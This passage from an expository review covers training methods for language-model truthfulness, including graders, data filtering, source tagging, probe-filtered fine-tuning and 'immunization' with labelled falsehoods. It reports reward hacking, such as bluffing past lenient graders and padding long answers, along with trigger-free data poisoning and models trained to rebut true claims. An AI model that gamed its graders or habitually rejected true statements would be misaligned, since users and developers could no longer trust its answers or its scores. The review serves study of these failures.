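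A lenient checker, by contrast, rewards bluffing. Kalai and colleagues note that language models sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, and four of their ten benchmarks rely on such graders. A lower threshold for answering increases the reward for bluffing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that reward, a model with no chance of answering correctly still gains by bluffing if the checker accepts more than one in ten of its wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade TruthRL's answers on CRAG, and its net score stayed between 35.6 and 39.7. The model therefore probably hadn't just learned to exploit one checker, though all three graders could share a weakness.

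Long answers give a model more ways to exploit a checker. According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model can inflate its reward even when the reward accounts for the level of detail, for example by filling an answer with true statements that have little to do with the question.

A three-valued reward also gives all errors the same score. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong. They acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so even a model that follows stated confidence targets perfectly has to guess the stakes in most conversations.

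### Questions without an answer key

Training concentrates on questions with short, settled answers because developers can mark those answers automatically. They can do this for "In what year did Marie Curie die?" but not for "Is this contract fair to the tenant?" From this training, a model may learn particular facts, learn to decline more often, or learn to recognise when its answers are unreliable. Only the last would make its answers more accurate on subjects the training never covered.

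A model's error rate can fall without its answers becoming more accurate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, then learns to decline half of the questions at random. It now gets 30 right and 20 wrong. Its errors have halved, but its factual accuracy on the questions it answers is still 60%.

TruthRL's results on question sets outside its training data are evidence of something better than this, because the answers also became more accurate. But those were also factual questions with answer keys, and He and colleagues found that such gains can nearly disappear on harder questions. They trained a model on mathematics problems and HotpotQA, then measured how far the accuracy of its answers fell short of the stated target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%.

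| Test | Shortfall, ordinary training | Shortfall, training with targets |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| AA-Omniscience | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

These figures are for the larger of their two models, which has 30 billion parameters. When it had to answer every SimpleQA Verified question, it got 8.3% right. If its answers had been 8.3% accurate at every target, its shortfall would have been 37.5 points, so the training had barely improved the accuracy of the answers it gave. Its score, which deducts points for errors, was still much better than the ordinary model's (−0.13 against −0.31) because it declined more questions. It made fewer errors but was not much better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. To find out whether a model has the same problem in a new field, a developer needs an expert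 to check a sample of the answers it still gives.

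## Removing, marking and choosing training data

Developers use raters and answer keys to judge answers that a model can already produce. They can also intervene earlier, in the training data. Besides adding labelled falsehoods, as in immunization, they can remove text they believe to be false, mark each document with its source, or choose which examples to use in fine-tuning. In each case, the information about truth depends on who or what separates true text from false.

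| Intervention | What the developer does | Who or what decides what is false |
|---|---|---|
| Removing false text | deletes claims or documents | a fact-checker, a reference source, a classifier, or a model's own response to the text |
| Marking sources | adds a label, such as a web address | nobody directly; the model learns which sources agree with the rest of its training text |
| Choosing fine-tuning data | keeps the claims that pass a test | reference documents, or a classifier that reads the model's internal vectors |

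### Removing false text

Nobody can check billions of web pages by hand, so developers filter pretraining text with classifiers, which often score quality rather than truth. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used one to keep the highest-scoring 70% of a large collection of web text. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on this text scored 37.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% without this filter. But a model trained without the filter on 50% more text also scored 37.8%. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, and 2.6 points is about 21 questions, so the improvement may be due to chance.

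A false page can be as well written as a true one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models on text asserting false facts and tested ways to screen such text. The false facts did not affect the results of screens based only on the text, but they did affect a detector based on the model's response to it. Because this detector in effect relies on the model to identify falsehoods, it would probably miss any that the model already treats as true. It also detects only traits that its designers chose in advance.

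### Why true text is not enough

Even a perfect filter would leave a base model that states falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues prove. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a false set E. The training text is a finite sample from a larger body of text that contains only valid statements. For any base model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
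- **err_iiv** is the model's error rate on an imaginary "is it valid?" test. Half the test statements are valid and appear as often as they do in the larger body of text. The other half are false statements picked at random from E. The model counts as calling a statement valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
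- **δ** compares two totals for the statements that the model calls valid: the probability that the model gives them, and their share of the larger body of text. It is the difference between the two.

Suppose the larger body of text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample includes only 800 of those birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so there are 1,000 true statements (V) and 364,000 false ones (E). The model has memorised the 800 birthdays and generates each with probability 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 people, so for each of them it spreads a total probability of 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates.

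Each of those guesses has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model calls all of them invalid. It is wrong about the 200 true ones. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. |V|/|E| is 0.3%. The 800 statements that the model calls valid have a total probability of 80% in the model and make up 80% of the text, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore

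err ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses 20% of the time and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can fail the test. If it classifies a false statement as valid, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If it classifies true statements as invalid, it must still place about as much probability below the threshold as those statements have in the text. True statements below the threshold can receive at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in all, so the rest goes to false statements.

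Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. Their proof assumes error-free training text, and they expect a higher error rate when the text contains falsehoods.

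A model trained only on true text can also make errors because it is too simple for the task. Older language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" (her mind) and "He lost it and was completely out of" (his mind), because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it predicts the wrong word at least half the time.

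### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, only by seeing it, whereas systematic facts, such as the sum of two numbers, follow from rules. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues' bound implies that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

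The rule applies even if the model remembers every fact it saw only once. It uses those facts to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 randomly chosen birthday notices concern people who appear only once, then about 20% of future notices will concern people who have not appeared at all. A model that imitates the text will write about such people equally often, and it will have to guess their birthdays. In a supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the others. Its error rate is close to the minimum set by the rule, so no one could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models.

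The exact version has correction terms. If s is the share of training examples whose question receives an answer only once, N is the number of training examples and every question has 364 wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

When s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. The simple rule is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

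Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first proved a version of the rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They warned that it covers only one statistical cause of false statements, and that models might make fewer errors when documents contain several facts each. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the rule in controlled simulations, where the error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved the error rate in some cases. The extra weight adds no information about truth. The model probably makes fewer errors because it repeats familiar facts more often than the text justifies, which increases δ in the bound and leaves less probability for guesses.

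The rule gives no useful minimum error rate for national capitals, because nearly all of them appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Models often invent academic references, even though real ones also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers. This is consistent with the rule, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

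### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

If a developer fine-tunes the model from the birthday example to answer "I don't know" about the 200 people who weren't in its original training data, its error rate falls to zero, even though it has learned no new birthdays.

The bound still holds, because δ has grown. The model now generates statements such as "I don't know this person's birthday" 20% of the time, and these are valid but absent from the larger body of text. The statements the model classifies as valid have a total probability of 100% in the model but only 80% in the text, so δ is 20%. V now has 2,000 statements, which raises |V|/|E| to 0.5%. The bound becomes 20% − 0.5% − 20%, which is below zero and so rules nothing out.

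Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a program with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They also expect well-trained chat models to be poorly calibrated, but by calibration they mean how closely a model's output matches the frequencies in its training text. A model that often declines to answer can still report its confidence accurately.

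Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text teaches a base model how often people admit ignorance, but not which facts are missing from its own training. If 5% of the text about unfamiliar people's birthdays says "I don't know", a calibrated model will produce that phrase about 5% of the time when it writes about the birthdays of people absent from its training data, and a guess the other 95%. Later training, such as with a reward that penalises wrong answers, has to connect the phrase with the facts the model lacks.

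### Which falsehoods survive training

In practice, filters miss some false text, and some of what they miss does more harm than the rest. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

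Krestnikov then divided the probability each model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Parameters | Against random errors | Against a consistent false rule | Same, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
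| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned more probability to correct solutions than to random errors, but not more than to consistent errors. The smaller models can score low without favouring errors, because very small models spread some of their probability over solutions that never appeared in the training text, and the measure counts these against the correct one. The false rules also produced slightly shorter solutions, to which models assign more probability, and this accounts for about half of the gap below 50% in the third column.

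Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. These models preferred the correct solution in 54–57% of pairs against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent false rule, so the preference for truth did not grow with size. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions instead of half, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. In an exception to the general pattern, models with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs when the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

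An earlier version of the paper explained the results by arguing that a model that compresses its training text should favour the truth over random errors, because random errors take more information to describe than a single rule. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on how much information it takes to describe the errors. The evidence for it came from comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If the correct solution has a probability of 50% and ten wrong ones have 5% each, the correct one wins every comparison, although the model has no overall preference for truth. In one control, adding a second false rule raised the score on such comparisons from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's share of the total stayed at 48%.

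These are small models trained mostly on artificial problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the same weakness appeared with Wikipedia text in which a program had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and made similar swaps throughout. The models showed no preference for the true paragraphs. If this holds more widely, a model may discount scattered wrong dates for Marie Curie's death but learn a misconception that many pages repeat in the same form. A filter that looks for disagreement between documents would also miss such a misconception.

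### From false documents to wrong decisions

Most studies of data poisoning plant a cue in the training text that later activates the bad behaviour. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used false statements with no such cue, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They continued the training of eight models with 1,000 false statements for each target country. As a control, they gave a copy of each model the same training with the true capitals, which let them separate the effects of the falsehoods from the ordinary side effects of further training. In one experiment, a model's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 4.4 points after false training, only 0.3 points more than after true training.

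The models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases when asked to choose directly between it and the true one. Tian and Rizoiu then had the models play a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

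| Model | Favoured the false capital when asked directly | Game picked the false capital, after true → false training | Game picked the true capital, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

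Across all eight models, false training raised the rate of false picks in the game by only 1.7–14.4 points. The increase was small partly because the game's rule can correct any single wrong answer. But individual answers in the game also favoured the false capital less than direct answers did. The smallest model always favoured the false capital when asked directly, but when a question in the game separated the true capital from the false one, its answer matched the false one only 42% of the time. Counting only false picks also understates the damage from false training. Gemma-2-9B lost 26 points of accuracy but picked the false capital only 10 points more often, so many of its new errors were other cities.

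A model could answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu tried two repairs. Further training on text that left out the target countries did not remove the false answers, and in one study they became more common. Training on the true statements worked for direct questions. When the false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training, corrected models favoured the true capital 96.4–100% of the time. But their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance, while control models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. The corrected models' answers to the game's questions had become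 almost uninformative. They had not gone back to the false capital, which the game picked on only 25 of 825 boards.

This result comes from three runs of one model. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and accuracy in the game was then 82.7% after correction. In other models, correction also harmed the controls. It is therefore uncertain how often true statements fail to repair a model's decisions, but a developer who tests only the direct answer could miss the failure.

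Tian and Rizoiu also studied real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. Models trained on them asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. In another experiment, passages that combined the correct figure of 24 with the phrase "arrests for arson" still produced the false claim in 58% of answers. A filter that checked only the numbers would have kept those passages.

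### Marking where text comes from

Marking keeps doubtful text in the training set but gives the model a way to tell it apart from the rest. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues give evidence, first presented in 2023, that a model can learn to use such marks. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training set, while definitions with another tag always contradicted them.

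The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions or answers. The model relied more on the new definitions with the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so it could only have learned the difference from the earlier training. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It also did not generalise fully. On one test, the model did better with definitions carrying a tag it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable tag.

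The model learned which tag marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the training set, without being told which definitions were true. Such agreement indicates truth only if the rest of the training set is true. If most of the text repeated a misconception, the same process could teach a model to give less weight to the source that corrected it.

Gao and colleagues applied marking to ordinary pretraining. They placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average score of a standard model trained on 50% more text. On TruthfulQA it scored 38.5%, against 35.2% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. Scrambled domains also worked, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping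 documents from the same source.

A user of such a model can also put a web address in the prompt. On a test of common knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The user supplies the information about which source is reliable by choosing the address.

Marking can also make a model worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with labels that showed which grammar had produced each sequence. When used without labels, these models predicted the next symbol no better on average than models trained without them. Given only the first five symbols of a sequence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with the fullest labels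 never did. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well, and a model trained with partial labels did better than both. The models trained with labels apparently depended on them and needed a long prompt to infer a missing label.

Factual questions are often short, so this could matter in practice. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues put five worked examples before each question, which may have given their model enough context. Artificial grammars differ too much from ordinary questions for the evidence from them to settle this.

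A model may also be able to identify a source as unreliable and still repeat its claims. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, each with a web address. In one task, the only document with the answer was untrustworthy, such as fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman told the models to ignore such sources and to answer "I don't know" if necessary. Every model repeated the unreliable claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all of them could identify the better sources. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. The best of these models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

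### Choosing fine-tuning data

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on text it has written itself can work better than fine-tuning it on text known to be true. The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They used either Wikipedia text or the model's own writing, split into single claims.

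They then filtered the claims in one of two ways. An external filter kept a claim if the reference document supported it. An internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors and predicts whether a claim is true. Another model joined the remaining claims into new training text. If no claims remained, the training example became a refusal. The table shows the share of claims in Mistral-7B's answers that the reference documents supported.

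| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Own writing, random claims | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Own writing, claims the documents supported | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Own writing, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

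The researchers treated all the claims in the two Wikipedia rows as true, so the probe cannot have helped by removing falsehoods. It probably helped by removing true claims that were unfamiliar to the model. When a model trains on the birthday of someone absent from its earlier training data, it may learn to state birthdays without any basis. Training on familiar claims teaches it to state facts it has already learned.

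The model's own writing, filtered by the probe, gave the highest accuracy for all three models on all three subjects, although for Llama-2 on plots its lead over the external filter was only 0.1 points. The gains also carried over from one subject to another, but fine-tuning on the same subject worked better. The comparison with the original model overstates the improvement, because Mistral-7B made about 63 claims in each biography before fine-tuning, but afterwards made about 10 and declined 29% of the requests. The other rows give a fairer comparison because every training set had the same number of claims.

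*Knowingly Wrong* gives another reason to consider what a model already believes. It compared text instructing a model to assert a false claim with text describing a world where the claim was true. The instructions made the model behave worse in other ways for 11 of the 12 claims. Fine-tuning data that openly conflicts with a model's beliefs can therefore do harm beyond the false claim itself.

The probe decides which claims to keep, using information about truth from both the model and reference documents. The researchers trained it on claims they had checked against the documents (for biographies, claims about 250 people), then used it to label claims about thousands of other people. This saves a great deal of checking, but it works only where the model's internal vectors differ between true and false claims. If a model has learned a widespread misconception as firmly as a fact, the probe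 may accept it, and fine-tuning would then reinforce the error.

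## Fine-tuning on falsehoods labelled as false

Where a filter tries to keep misconceptions out of the training data, model immunization puts them in on purpose, with labels and corrections.

### The method and the argument for it

A training pair might consist of the claim "Drinking bleach is good for you" and the correction "This is false. Bleach is poisonous and can kill you." In the 2025 pilot by Raza and colleagues, the model received the claim as input and learned to produce the correction. Standard supervised fine-tuning does this by minimising

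−ln P(correction | false claim).

Making the correction more likely makes every other reply to the same input less likely, including agreement. But the formula does not include the probability that the model will write the claim elsewhere, such as in an essay on home remedies. The method therefore depends on generalisation even for claims in its training set.

Raza and colleagues set out four design choices:

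- Dosage is the share of false claims in the fine-tuning data. They recommend 5–10%, with truthful examples making up the rest.
- Labelling means giving every false claim an explicit label and a correction.
- Quarantine means storing the false claims separately until fine-tuning, after fact-checkers have verified each one.
- Diversity means covering many subjects and styles of misinformation. Developers can write artificial falsehoods to fill gaps and add "booster" updates when new ones spread.

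The argument for the method has three premises: a model needs negative examples to learn to be truthful, misinformation has recurring linguistic patterns, and a model trained to reject those patterns in one subject will also reject them in others. If all three are true, a few thousand labelled claims could protect a model against falsehoods that no fact-checker has examined.

### The two experiments

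The pilot fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 500 false claims labelled as false. On 100 questions designed to elicit misinformation, the number of truthful answers rose from 60 to 78. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the number of correct answers fell from 85 to 84. Many of the remaining failures on the misinformation questions were refusals or small errors rather than endorsements of the false claim.

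The pilot also trained the model on truthful answers, apparently from TruthfulQA, to preserve its general knowledge. Because TruthfulQA also targets misconceptions, this training could have produced some of the improvement even without the 500 false claims. The proportion of false claims in the training data is also uncertain, since a proportion of 5% would require 9,500 truthful examples and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions.

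The later study used 1,611 false claims, 30,609 truthful pairs and four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. It tested rejection on 200 false claims that were not in the training set.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before → after | False claims rejected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2% → 47.6% | 41.5% → 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.1% → 48.3% | 43.0% → 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.3% → 55.8% | 47.5% → 79.0% |
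| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.7% → 58.2% | 51.0% → 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% → 52.5% | 45.8% → 76.0% |

A gain of 30 points on 200 claims is much too large to be due to chance. But these are small models from 2023 and 2024. Popular chatbots now reject many well-known false narratives without this training, so they have less room to improve.

Raza and colleagues also varied the dose for Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested its general knowledge with MMLU.

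| Dosage | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit comes by the 5% dose. Going from 5% to 20% adds only 12 of the 200 claims, and the small differences on TruthfulQA above 5% could be chance. The loss of general knowledge grows with the dose. At 20%, the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the original model's. Raza and colleagues give the loss as 1.9 points, but that is the drop from the 10% dose.

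The recommended dose is also ambiguous. Raza and colleagues define it as a share of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, but the 1,611 false claims are 5% of the *examples*, alongside 30,609 truthful pairs. If a false claim and its correction average 60 tokens, the dose is almost 10% of tokens when truthful pairs average 30 tokens, and under 3% when they average 120. Anyone trying to reproduce the result could therefore use a very different amount of false text.

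### How much of the gain comes from the false claims?

The 0% row has the same scores as the original Mistral model in the first table, so it appears to be that model without fine-tuning. The immunized models trained on both false claims with corrections and a large set of truthful pairs. No version trained on the truthful pairs alone, so some of the improvement might come from those pairs, or from practice at answering in the expected form.

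The other rows give some evidence that the false claims contribute. All the models from 2% upwards had truthful training, and rejection still rose by 14.5 points between 2% and 5%. The first 17 points, between 0% and 2%, could have come from either kind of data.

Even the comparison between doses may involve differences other than the share of false data. If only the 1,611 claims were available, a 20% dose would require repeating claims or cutting the truthful pairs to 6,444. If the pairs were cut, the lower MMLU score at that dose might come from having less truthful data rather than more false data.

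### A model that rejects everything

Raza and colleagues report no rejection rate for true claims. A model that answered "That is false" to every statement would score 100% on their test. The reported gain is therefore compatible with very different outcomes, as in this invented example:

| Model | Rejects false claims | Rejects true claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before immunization | 46% | 10% | 36 points |
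| After, if it has learned to tell them apart | 76% | 10% | 66 points |
| After, if it has learned to say no more often | 76% | 40% | 36 points |

The other tests cannot show which of these happened. Every TruthfulQA question invites a misconception, so a model that habitually debunks claims will often answer correctly. On MMLU, a model mostly has to pick the best of four options, which it can do well even if it rejects true statements in conversation.

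Raza and colleagues recognise that a model may reject true statements that resemble the false ones it trained on. They propose using small doses of falsehoods and plenty of truthful data, but do not measure whether this works. The 30,609 truthful pairs would guard against the problem if many of them contained true claims for the model to confirm. If they are ordinary questions and answers, nearly every claim presented on its own in the training data is false, and the model could easily learn to reject any claim.

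Other experiments confirm this danger. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which models learn an unintended rule from a batch of fine-tuning data. They found that Tülu 3, a model with public training data, had learned to rebut true claims about inventions, and they traced this fault to about 250 examples that rebutted false ones. Adding examples with true claims reduced the fault. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said that this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer, so the error plainly did not come from a lack of knowledge.

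In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built training data from debates between two models about trivia questions. They trained one version of Mistral-7B only to resist wrong answers and another to accept right ones as well. Half the test cases pressed the model to drop a right answer, and the other half offered it a right answer in place of a wrong one.

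| Mistral-7B | Resisted a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Trained only to resist | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Trained to do both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |

A test of resistance alone would have favoured the model trained only to resist, because it would have shown the model's gain of almost 40 points but not its equally large loss. Overall, that model was slightly worse than the original. The training used preferences between replies rather than claims with corrections, so the effect of immunization may differ in size.

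A rejection can also contain a new error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, inserted wrong equations into mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini could otherwise solve. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,054 examples that each began with a correction. Its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 95.1% on problems with wrong equations, but fell from 98.0% to 95.3% on problems without them. The model now attempted a correction every time, but even in the best version only 80.4% of its corrections were right. A test of immunization should therefore check whether the model's correction is right, as well as whether it rejects the falsehood.

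### Does truthfulness require negative examples?

The strongest experimental support for training on falsehoods comes from Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to school science questions and another copy on wrong answers. For each option in a multiple-choice question, they then subtracted one model's score from the other's:

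score = ln P₊(answer | question) − ln P₋(answer | question).

P₊ is the probability from the model trained on right answers, and P₋ is the probability from the model trained on wrong ones. The option with the highest score wins. (The actual scores are averages per character, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.)

One of the questions asks what a flower can become. The right answer is "a fruit", and "a leaf" is one of the wrong ones. Suppose the two models give these scores:

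| Answer | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fruit | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| a leaf | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

The model trained on right answers scores "a leaf" slightly higher than "a fruit". The gap is much larger in the model trained on wrong answers, so subtracting that model's scores from the first model's leaves "a fruit" with the higher score.

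On the ARC-Challenge test, the original Mistral-7B got 60.0% right. Training it on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66.3%, and combining that model with one trained on an equal number of wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Unlike the immunization study, this comparison includes a model trained only on correct material. The amount of data cannot explain the difference, because doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one point, while going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15.

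Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has, since a few hundred mistakes can hardly teach it much science. Plausible wrong answers worked best, which fits this explanation. However, even answers taken from an unrelated test raised accuracy to about 70%. A model trained on unrelated answers may learn which phrases are common in general. Subtracting its score would then correct for a bias towards common phrases, without using information about which answers are false.

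The result does not apply directly to generating text, because both models score a short list of options written by people. A system that writes freely must choose from all possible continuations, and subtracting the scores can rank absurd ones highly. If a string of nonsense scored −9 with one model and −12 with the other, the difference would be 3, well above the 0.5 for "a fruit". Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that their two-model system is hard to use for generation and suggest using it to judge candidate answers.

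They also use falsehoods in nearly the opposite way to immunization. The model trained on wrong answers learns to *state* falsehoods, and the system uses it only for subtraction. Immunization trains a single model to reply to falsehoods with corrections. Evidence that the subtraction works is therefore only indirect evidence that the corrections work.

Negative examples can be useful, but a model can become more truthful without training on them. Mistral-7B, for example, became much more accurate after training on claims from its own writing that a probe had accepted. Someone had to label false claims to build the probe, but the model did not train on them as falsehoods.

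A weaker version of the premise is more plausible, namely that a model that has learned a fact may still not use it to reject a falsehood. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) reports that Llama-2-13B answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly, but only 24.3% of questions about the same facts when they contained a false premise. Feng and colleagues likewise used problems that the models could solve when the wrong equations were left out. Training a model to challenge a premise could help in such cases without adding new facts.

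### Can a model recognise misinformation by its language?

Raza and colleagues list six patterns: hedged assertions, false presuppositions, invented citations, emotive language, false balance between fringe and mainstream views, and misleading hints about timing. The form of a sentence affects how models respond to it. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model 2%. In one analysis, the best predictor of rejection was the grammatical setting of the presupposition, such as a question or a negated sentence.

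But true statements often have the same form as false ones. Compare these two questions:

- When did the US government apologise for the Tuskegee syphilis study?
- When did the US government apologise for faking the Moon landings?

The questions "Why did the US government apologise for the Tuskegee study?" and "Why did the US government apologise for faking the Moon landings?" both presuppose an apology. The government did apologise for the Tuskegee study, in 1997, but it never faked the Moon landings. A model that reacts to the shared pattern will treat the questions alike, so the pattern doesn't help it tell true premises from false ones. Similarly, "According to a Stanford study" introduces both real and invented studies. Some patterns may still be more common in falsehoods, and a model could use them as a reason to check more carefully.

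This complicates the claim that immunization has a "direct" signal about truth. The signal is direct for the labelled claims in the training set, but a model that has learned only the patterns judges new claims by their style. Alternatively, the model may have learned to check users' claims against what it already knows. It would then be responding to truth, but only where its knowledge is right. The two explanations predict different responses to true claims that sound like misinformation, and to soberly worded false claims about subjects the model knows well.

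*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) fine-tuned models on questions with false premises and matching questions with true premises, and the models had to say which were which. The evaluation measured both how many false premises the models caught and how often their warnings were right, so a model could not do well by objecting to everything.

### Does rejection transfer to other subjects?

In the later study by Raza and colleagues, a model trained on health claims alone rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. The average outside health was 65.2%. Raza and colleagues call this partial but meaningful transfer.

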